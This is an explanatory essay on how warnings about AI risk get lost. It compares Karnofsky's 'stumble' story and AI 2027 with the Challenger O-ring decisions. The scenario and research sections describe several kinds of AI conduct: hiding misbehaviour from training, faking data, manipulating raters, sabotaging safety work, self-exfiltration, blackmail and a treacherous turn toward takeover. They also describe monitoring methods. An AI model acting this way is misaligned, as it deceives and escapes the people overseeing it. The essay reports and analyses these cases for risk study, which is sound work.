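# How warnings about advanced AI get ignored, and how that could end in catastrophe

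## What a warning is and how it gets lost

Many researchers and some former officials fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will follow the pattern of earlier disasters that people saw coming. In this scenario, AI systems show early signs of danger in tests or small incidents, but the companies that build them and the governments responsible for overseeing those companies explain the signs away or decide to accept the risk. Then something fails on a scale that leaves no chance to learn from the mistake.

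Jen Easterly, who headed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, briefly described this fear in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). That summer, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had taken several actions that their developers did not intend, and in one case had broken into another company's computers. Easterly thought people would find these incidents easy to dismiss because none of them did serious harm. She compared them to the intelligence reports before September 11, the engineers' worries about the space shuttle Challenger, the bad mortgages before 2008, and the tsunami studies before Fukushima.

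Lists like this are persuasive, but they combine three separate questions: whether a warning comes at all, whether it leads to action that works, and what turns a failure to act into a catastrophe. Many ignored warnings end in no harm, or in a loss that people can repair. Easterly's precedents are evidence about whether warnings lead to action. They can't show how often warnings come, because a disaster without one would not be on the list. They also can't show that ignoring a warning ends in permanent ruin, because the world recovered from all of these disasters.

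A warning is any information before a disaster that points to it, such as an argument, a test result, an incident or a forecast. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a much larger future danger visible. A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster without luck or a last barrier. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had done anything. But when people heed a warning and the harm never happens, the outcome looks just like a false alarm from the outside, and whoever took the precaution will struggle to prove that it did any good.

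### Frontier AI, misalignment and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and software. Frontier AI means the most capable of these at a given time, so the term covers different systems as companies build more capable ones.

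An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers shape a model's aims through training, largely by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing them in code. A model can learn to score well in ways nobody wanted.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds to this definition that there is no clear path to regaining control. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that the systems of that time were not capable enough to cause this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the strongest form of the fear, in which AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with human interests, probably causing extinction. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default result if companies soon build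 AI that far surpasses people.

Others think the usual picture of a single AI takeover is too narrow. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and a society can keep it at one level while losing it at another. A society can also lose control of something it cares about, such as its food supply, because AI disrupts it, even if no AI has taken charge. If they are right, this is a problem for anyone waiting for a warning, because a gradual loss of control may include no moment when a warning is obviously due.

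*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists behaviours that it calls "possible early warnings". Researchers have already produced these behaviours in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances. Models tried to preserve themselves, tried to copy themselves out of the computers that hold them, and resorted to blackmail. The word "possible" is fair, because an experiment designed to provoke a behaviour is weak evidence of how often it would occur unprovoked.

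### How a disaster incubates

The standard account of how organizations miss such signs comes from the British sociologist Barry Turner. In the 1970s he studied public inquiry reports on major disasters to find out what people had known beforehand and how they had interpreted it. The retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out the six stages he identified. First, people share beliefs about hazards and take precautions to match. Second, during the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misread them. Third, a precipitating event exposes the gap in the defences. The fourth stage is the disaster itself, which follows immediately, and the fifth is rescue and salvage. In the sixth, readjustment, people revise their beliefs and rules to fit what happened.

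Turner found several reasons why people miss the signs during incubation, often for years. Their rigid beliefs lead them to overlook the signs. They focus on a "decoy" problem, which is real but smaller. The organization dismisses complaints from outsiders. Relevant facts are scattered across a complicated situation, among many irrelevant ones. Safety rules are out of date, or nobody knows them, so nobody remarks on violations. People are also reluctant to fear the worst, and they play down a danger as it emerges. Turner thought that one person's blunder could not normally cause a large disaster, because that takes time and the resources of a large organization.

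Turner's signals go unnoticed or misunderstood. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people can see a signal clearly and still stop treating it as a warning. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept a known departure from its safety rules because nothing bad has happened yet. According to the University of Chicago Press's summary of her study of the Challenger accident, engineers and managers redefined each new instance of damage as an acceptable risk.

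Both accounts share a weakness, which is that they work backward from disasters. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, pointed out that investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. We therefore cannot learn from inquiries how many organizations live with similar anomalies for decades without harm. Turner also cautioned against judging decision-makers harshly using knowledge available only in hindsight.

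### Five places to lose a warning

Between a sign of danger and an effective response there are usually several people and several decisions. The warning can disappear at any of these points:

1. Nobody detects it. The right test does not exist, or the system under test gives nothing away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that models can now often tell when someone is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy.
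2. Somebody detects it but does not pass it on to anyone with the power to act. The economist Thomas Schelling, in a foreword that SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) excerpts, wrote of the contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of".
3. The people in charge hear it and do not believe it.
4. They believe it, but other interests outweigh it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that competition could push developers to deploy unsafe systems even though this serves nobody's interest.
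5. They act, but too weakly or too late. Schelling's foreword covers this as well: people hold back until they feel certain that the moment for action has come, and by then the chance has usually gone.

These are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Better tests help detect a danger, but they don't help when a company's managers already believe the danger is real and have decided that falling behind a rival would be worse. Chin and colleagues similarly describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A breakdown in any one part can be enough to lose control.

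Timing also matters a great deal for governments. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy changes when three separate streams meet. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that officials must recognize something as a problem, somebody must have a workable proposal, and the political mood must allow it. The short period in which all three coincide is called a policy window. An accident can open one, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", who attach a solution they favour to whatever problem has just come up.

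The solution generally has to exist already, because attention moves to the next problem before anyone can design one from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anything comes of them. A shocking event does not guarantee a window. Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect of a crisis depends on factors such as how clear its causes are and whether organized groups are ready to use it. A proposal that reaches the agenda must still survive bargaining and vetoes before it becomes law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied the idea to AI, cautioning that the opportunity to set up effective rules may not last.

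*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reports complaints that scholars use the vocabulary of Kingdon's scheme without agreeing on its definitions. It is also easy to say afterwards that a policy window was open. The scheme is more useful as a checklist of what a warning still needs once people believe it.

### Why ignoring an alarm can be reasonable

People often ignore warnings without being stupid or acting in bad faith. Roberta Wohlstetter, an American strategic analyst, studied why the United States failed to foresee Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. She separated signals, the information that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of information that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. The signals included decoded Japanese cables and ship movements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.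 The Americans had the relevant materials but missed the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones", according to a passage quoted by Zarate and Sokolski (2009) in *Nuclear Heuristics*. Wohlstetter also found that plenty of evidence at the time supported all the wrong interpretations, which looked wrong only after the attack.

The difficulty is worse when the disaster is rare, even if the alarm is good. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* considers an analyst who must choose between alerting a superior and waiting to learn more, and treats the choice partly as one of updating prior probabilities. This means starting with how likely the disaster was before any signal arrived, then using Bayes' rule to adjust for how much more often the signal appears when a disaster is coming than when it is not.

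Take some invented numbers. There are 100,000 plants, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster this year. Each has an alarm that sounds in 95% of cases where a disaster is on its way, and in 5% of cases where none is. Of the 100 plants heading for disaster, 95 get an alarm. But so do 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. That makes 5,090 alarms, of which 95 are true:

P(disaster, given an alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

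A manager who hears this fairly reliable alarm and shrugs will be right about 98 times in 100.

Now suppose a second, equally reliable alarm sounds at the same plant, and its errors are independent of the first's. The probability of disaster rises to about 27%, and a third such alarm raises it to 87%. (If all three merely repeat one report, they count as one.) This is why failing to pass warnings on does so much harm. Three offices can each receive one alarm and sensibly disregard it, even though the three alarms together are strong evidence of a coming disaster.

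An alarm can be worth acting on even if it is probably false. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and always works, and a disaster costs $1 billion. Responding to all 5,090 alarms costs $5.09 billion, nearly all of it wasted, but prevents $95 billion in losses. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, exceeds the precaution's cost. Since 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, responding is worthwhile if the loss is more than about 54 times that cost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reasons similarly. It is uncertain whether the people who expect the most extreme risks are right, but says the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious if they are.

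This argument can easily be abused, because a large enough imagined loss will justify any precaution against any danger, however far-fetched. Albert Wohlstetter, Roberta's husband and a nuclear strategist, complained of this in 1963, in another passage that Zarate and Sokolski quote, and urged extreme scepticism towards sweeping predictions that come with a demand for urgent and sweeping action. Precautions can also do harm, and people who have sat through many false alarms stop listening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Less drastic responses are part of the way out, since an extra round of testing or a short delay can be worthwhile on evidence that would never justify shutting down an industry.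 Easterly, who grants that not every warning calls for drastic action, mainly wanted a weekly meeting of company experts and security officials, with a White House official who could order more tests.

With AI, the harder problem is the starting probability, because there are no 100,000 plants to count. Someone who starts by putting the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 should move to 68% on hearing the alarm in the example, while someone who starts at 1 in 100,000 should move to roughly 1 in 5,000. Both have reasoned correctly from the same test result, but they will want very different responses to it.

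A quiet alarm is also evidence, but how strong it is depends on how reliably the alarm catches coming disasters. If it catches 95% of them, a quiet alarm should lower the estimate of the person who began at 1 in 10 to about 0.6%. If it catches only 30%, because models recognize tests and behave well during them, that person's estimate falls only to 7.6%, not far below the original 10%.

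## Two written scenarios: Karnofsky's story and AI 2027

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which the people who warn about AI keep being wrong. AI systems spread through transport, industry and the armed forces, and occasionally one makes a fatal mistake, such as a driverless truck driving into oncoming traffic or a military drone killing civilians. Some people ask for regulation and a few predict catastrophe. Engineers make the systems smarter and accidents decrease, so people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. By the time somebody is about to build an AI that could outwit its makers, the critics have a long record of failed predictions. The builders can point to falling accident rates, a thriving industry and a new system that has behaved well in tests.

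Bostrom thought this lesson would fail just when people relied on it most. Suppose an AI's aims conflict with those of its makers. While it is weak, it does best by cooperating, since they would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. A smarter AI understands this better, so its behaviour improves until it is strong enough to get its way regardless, and then it stops cooperating. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, a dangerous AI that is clever enough will pass the same tests as a safe one, so passing them is no evidence of safety.

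### Karnofsky's story

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned a similar idea into a longer story, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on his blog, Cold Takes, in January 2023. He called it his default picture of what happens if people pay little attention to the risk of misaligned AI.

At first, companies use AI for profitable but ordinary work such as customer service. The warnings are obvious. The systems give customers false information, explain how to do dangerous things, insult people or refuse reasonable questions. Companies need a product that works, so they set up situations that provoke the bad behaviour and train the AI against it. The problems become much rarer, and some observers celebrate that the market has taken care of safety. Nobody has ignored a warning at this stage, but the companies have learned to trust a method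 that they can check only against the faults they can see.

Some years later, AI systems are about as useful to a research team as a top human scientist. They improve AI algorithms and design computer chips. They also help with safety research, which gets far less money and attention. Companies start giving them open-ended goals, such as finding a profitable new trading strategy, and the warnings become more serious. Some AIs fake data to make their new algorithms look better than the old ones. Others break into bank accounts and steal money, or manipulate the people who train them into giving good ratings.

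As before, the companies train the AIs against whatever they caught them doing, and reported incidents fall again. Karnofsky worries that an AI that loses reward only when someone catches it can improve its score by behaving honestly or by hiding better, and the training does not distinguish between the two. To use invented numbers, suppose AIs misbehave 1,000 times a month and people catch half of the cases, so they count 500 incidents. After retraining, they count 50. The AIs might now misbehave only 100 times a month, with people still catching half, or they might still misbehave 1,000 times, with people catching one case in 20. People could tell which is true only if they had independent knowledge of the detection rate.

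Karnofsky then writes an argument between two people at an AI company, A and B. A has a chart showing concerning incidents plummeting as the models become more powerful, and projects that a big enough model should have essentially none. B replies that the AIs might be getting more patient and harder to catch. When A asks for evidence, B says the company should need evidence that the risk is low before it goes ahead. B proposes a halt, then lobbying for regulation of all AI companies, then much tighter security, and finally just a larger share of the budget for speculative safety research. A rejects all of these because rival companies or other countries would get ahead.

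Versions of this debate happen in many places, and companies keep deploying AI. It manages corporate finances, helps politicians write laws and runs fleets of drones. AIs also do much of the work of building other AIs. Researchers get better at reading what goes on inside the models, and a system they examine at random often appears to be seeking as much power as it can get without people noticing. AIs rob a bank after the bank's own AIs disable its security. An AI-rights party takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AIs have manipulated or bribed its members.

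Many people now demand an immediate halt. Others say the readings are unreliable, or that the incidents are anomalies and their country must stay ahead. A halt would come too late anyway, because by the time someone diagnoses an incident, developers have greatly improved the AI behind it. Eventually AIs run entire companies and countries, and people cannot take back control. Karnofsky leaves open whether the AIs kill everyone. He also thinks real progress might be so fast that some of these warnings never appear, and says he included them to show that even intense warnings might not be enough.

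Some of the early failures look preventable with ordinary engineering. A company could have a separate program test each new algorithm and record the results, so that the AI couldn't fake them. Customers whose money disappears will also complain. But checks take time, and a company that has gone a year without seeing a problem will be tempted to drop them. The story depends on companies repeatedly giving in to that temptation, and on training producing AIs with hidden aims of their own. Karnofsky says his argument for the second assumption is far from watertight. Training by trial and error might work as intended.

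### The evidence against Agent-4

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story with specific dates and quantities, set within world politics. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the group's material in a livelier style. The group wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose US rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's strategy is to build AIs that speed up AI research so that it can build better AIs sooner.

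The early warnings in *AI 2027* mostly stay inside OpenBrain. In January 2027 the company's safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 could probably hack into other computers, copy itself there and evade detection if it ever escaped. OpenBrain decides not to release the model but keeps using it for research. Outside the company, the only people who know Agent-2's full capabilities are a few dozen US officials and the Chinese spies who have infiltrated OpenBrain. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as public release, so it doesn't tell the institute about Agent-2. In February, China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The theft lets a Chinese company with far less computing power stay close behind.

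By spring, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human. It flatters users, hides failures and sometimes fabricates data. Training makes such incidents rarer, but as in Karnofsky's story, nobody can tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-3 also does some of its reasoning in long strings of numbers that it passes back to itself, which can carry far more information than written English but which people can't read. The company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they might talk to outsiders.

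Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies work at about 50 times human speed. It is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. It plans to design its successor to serve its own aims instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds two signs of this:

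- Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage it.
- Probes that pick up what a model is processing show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with either.

The safety team's third piece of evidence is that when it deliberately builds misaligned models, the company's training methods fail to fix them and its tests fail to expose them. Agent-4's good test results are therefore weak evidence that it is aligned. Sceptics inside the company answer that the probes often raise false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 is watching it.

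Each sign has an innocent explanation, but together they are stronger evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. The noise test and the probes are different methods, so they should not fail for the same reason, although Agent-3 is involved in both. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models show that a clean test result would not have ruled out misalignment, but they don't show whether Agent-4 is misaligned.

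### The leak, the vote and the two endings

The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 until they understand what is going on. Managers are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House, which also fears OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials.

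The concerned researchers warn the committee of a serious chance of AI takeover. Their opponents say the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or quickly negotiates a treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed. AI 2027 has two endings from this point.

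In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 becomes more careful and designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. In November, China's leader, frightened by his own experts' warnings about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

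As in Bostrom's account, the critics in AI 2027 are discredited. People remember that earlier fears of AI-made bioweapons and floods of disinformation came to nothing, so they dismiss the few who suspect Agent-5. By 2028 people treat AI safety researchers as a joke. The American and Chinese AIs agree to build a joint successor, and both governments celebrate the agreement as a peace deal. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories. AI 2027 puts the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027, a time of booming growth and great optimism.

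In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but cuts the shared memory its copies use to coordinate and then brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate older versions of the model and ask each one the same questions about its work. The copies can't agree on a story, so their answers contradict one another, which gives the researchers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. They build a less capable replacement that reasons in readable English, and use it to develop successors that have the aims their developers intended.

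The two committees have the same evidence. It is inconclusive partly because nobody has stopped to collect more, and a fairly small investigation settles the matter. This supports the case for modest, reversible responses to uncertain warnings. But the happy ending also needs a lot of luck. Within months, the researchers solve a problem that nobody had solved before. OpenBrain loses its lead, and the president has to give it the computing power of its American competitors. In April 2028, some researchers beg for more time before the company builds a vastly superhuman AI, but they do not get it.

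Only a few people stay in control in that ending. One of the authors told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the committee ends up in charge because it decides the AIs' goals. The authors recommend neither ending. In 2026 they published the path they prefer, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe it as a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Thomas Larsen, another author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

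### Reassurance and rivalry

Karnofsky's companies go wrong mainly because they misread good news. Company A's chart is accurate, and the company sincerely believes that its safety training has worked, so no warning reaches anyone who would have to weigh it against profit. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain's own experts show its leaders evidence that the model might be plotting against them. The leaders carry on because they think stopping would be worse. A better test would help Company A most, while the Oversight Committee needs some assurance that China would stop as well.

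The two scenarios partly overlap. A falls back on competition whenever B makes a concrete proposal, so a more honest chart might not have changed A's mind. OpenBrain's leaders also reassure themselves after they vote. They are easily convinced that the quick fixes worked, and the months without an incident seem to confirm it. The two errors reinforce each other, because someone who feels unable to stop has a strong motive to believe that stopping is unnecessary.

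In October, the case for continuing is that China might otherwise take the lead. In November, China offers to stop as well, on terms that would remove much of this danger if the two sides could verify compliance. The president refuses because America is ahead. The committee had treated the race as imposed from outside, but the American government could have tried to end it and preferred to win. Neither story shows how competition affects real AI companies.

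### How the stories compare with events

The first public warnings did not take quite the form described in either scenario. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about a dangerous model only when someone leaks a memo in October 2027, after the company has lost much of its ability to supervise the model. In reality, the public already knew in 2026 about the AI break-in that Easterly described. That break-in more closely resembles the middle of Karnofsky's story, when AIs gain unauthorized access to other people's systems while pursuing their assigned goals. The next stage in his story is a fall in reported incidents, which would be hard to interpret if it happened.

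The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has checked the scenario's predictions several times. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. They also listed predictions that had missed. They saw no sign that China's government had brought the country's AI companies together into one national project, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario. The worst miss was on public attention to AI, where the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They wondered whether it was the right survey, because AI seemed to them a bigger public issue than a year before.

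Their dates have moved in both directions:

- In April 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year for the breakthrough in the authors' view, but they thought a later date more likely than not. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human coders was 2030.
- In July 2025 they pushed the median in their forecast back by a year and a half.
- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
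- In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The November revision came after METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if this is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. It had previously been one of the areas where reality lagged furthest behind. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the earlier low score came mostly from a change in their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers to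 begin with. The speed-up is evidently hard to measure, as METR would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace.

The reactions varied widely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought a takeover was possible within six to twelve months and wanted a pause. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

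All this bears mainly on how soon the scenario's danger could arrive. A correct forecast of how fast AI speeds up research is weak evidence about whether a model like Agent-4 would be misaligned or how a committee would vote. Those parts of the story are still in the future. But an earlier date would matter for warnings, because people would have less time to decide what to do about a troubling result.

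Some political assumptions already look doubtful. The story has one dominant American company, so a single committee can slow the leading project. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, instead has three dominant companies in the United States and a four-way race by early 2027. In a race like that, a vote at one company would achieve much less. But China's two-month lag, which decides the October debate, depends on a theft. In August the authors thought they had been basically right to predict a gap of about six months for mid-2026. With that much of a lead, a committee would have time for a few weeks of extra tests.

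### Does the detail mislead?

The main objection to both works is that a detailed story feels more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in the early 1980s with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events can never be more likely together than either is alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the combination easier to imagine.

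*AI 2027* has a lot of such reasons. If a story needs six things to happen, and each has a 70% chance given that the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of about 12%:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

A reader who finds every step plausible can easily arrive at a much higher estimate. Alexander's job was to make the text engaging, which if anything strengthens this effect.

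Karnofsky and the AI 2027 team both anticipated this. Karnofsky wrote that the details of his story were very unlikely to match the future, and that he wanted to convey some key dynamics. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their story one of many possible futures and admit that much of it is guesswork. Lifland said on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that people often talked about "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Writing out each step makes an author notice what has to be true, and gives critics something definite to disagree with. The risk of catastrophe could also be higher than the 12%, because other sequences could lead to the same end and the total risk is the sum over all of them.

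This is a good answer for incidental details, such as the company's name or the month of the leak, but the story depends on some of the others. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest, readable English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". The outcome also depends on a rival being close behind, and on research moving so fast that a few weeks' delay seems too long. AI 2027 also gives predictive accuracy as its goal, and its authors have graded themselves on it ever since, so they can't excuse every miss by calling the scenario an illustration.

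## Challenger and Columbia: a known fault that was accepted

The fictional committee in *AI 2027* has to decide whether inconclusive evidence is enough to stop a valuable project. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, and one of its contractors faced the same kind of decision on the night of January 27, 1986, and chose to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The next morning it broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing another seven people.

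NASA had known since 1981 or earlier about the faults that caused the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Long official inquiries into both accidents documented in unusual detail who knew what and how they convinced themselves to fly.

### How burned seals became normal

Two solid-fuel boosters supplied most of the shuttle's thrust at launch. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them from stacked steel segments. Each joint between segments had a rubber ring, called an O-ring, to keep in the burning gas, a second O-ring as a backup, and putty to protect the rings from the heat. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it in a fraction of a second.

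A test in 1977 showed that the joint did not work this way. Pressure bent the metal parts away from each other, so the gap opened just when the rings needed to close it, and the backup ring could lose contact. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes how engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design. One of their memos, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and the Commission found no reply to it. Thiokol did not think the movement would cause serious trouble, and the design was not changed.

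After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Nobody had expected the gas to touch the rings. The damage was not reported at the top-level review for the next flight. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the second ring in each joint was not a reliable backup, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part. In March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, NASA waived the rule.

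Damage to the rings became common in 1984, partly because of a safety check. Technicians tested each joint by forcing air into it, and they had raised the pressure to be sure of finding leaks. The higher pressure left holes in the putty that let hot gas through to the rings. Thiokol and NASA knew this, but thought the better test was worth it. They also had a calculation that the gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing.

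Then, on a flight in April 1985, the first ring in a booster's nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the gas reached the backup. The backup was more dependable in this joint than in the joints between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the analysis had failed for one joint, NASA should have distrusted it for the other. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his management that the same failure between two segments could end in "a catastrophe of the highest order".

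NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a "launch constraint", which is meant to hold up flights until someone resolves the problem or shows that it won't recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although the redesign was far from finished. Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission that he had recommended this because he was asked to.

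In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan found the same sequence repeating itself over these years:

1. A sign of danger appears.
2. Officials formally acknowledge that the risk has grown.
3. Engineers review the evidence and find a reason to think the damage tolerable.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies, and its safe return becomes evidence for the next review.

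In the normalization of deviance, each decision to accept damage can look reasonable because people compare the latest damage with what they have already accepted. After a few such decisions, they no longer compare it with the original design, which allowed no damage.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman rejected one of these reasons. Officials had said that the seals had a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman argued that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under a load the bridge was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

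The organization also cut detail from warnings as it passed them upward. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) gives Vaughan's term for this, "structural secrecy". After a January 1985 flight with unusually bad damage, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that named cold weather as a factor. By the top-level review, the analysis had shrunk to one chart that did not mention temperature.

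### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines, the manufacturer's engineers put the risk at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300.

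Managers could point to 24 flights without a loss, but this was much weaker evidence than it seems:

P(24 safe flights, if the risk is 1 in 100) = 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

P(24 safe flights, if the risk is 1 in 100,000) ≈ 1.00

The clean record was only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right than if the engineers were, so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind. The damaged O-rings were much stronger evidence of the risk. Feynman argued that a machine that fails once in 100,000 flights would have a long run of perfect flights, while a riskier one would show problems and near failures. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before it retired the fleet in 2011.

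### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). In the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the joints were at 53°F (12°C) and hot gas blew black soot past the first ring. Thiokol had since tested how quickly the rubber sprang back after being squeezed. In flight, a ring had well under a second to seal the joint. In the tests, a ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped.

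On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. The Rogers Commission took testimony from most of the people on the call. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said that with a 53°F limit, they might not be able to launch until April.

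Some evidence supported NASA's position. Soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. An O-ring had sealed in time in two tests at 30°F, though the tests did not use a real joint. Boisjoly could not quantify his concerns when asked.

Thiokol's people then left the call for half an hour to talk privately. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation, and Thiokol told NASA it now favoured launching.

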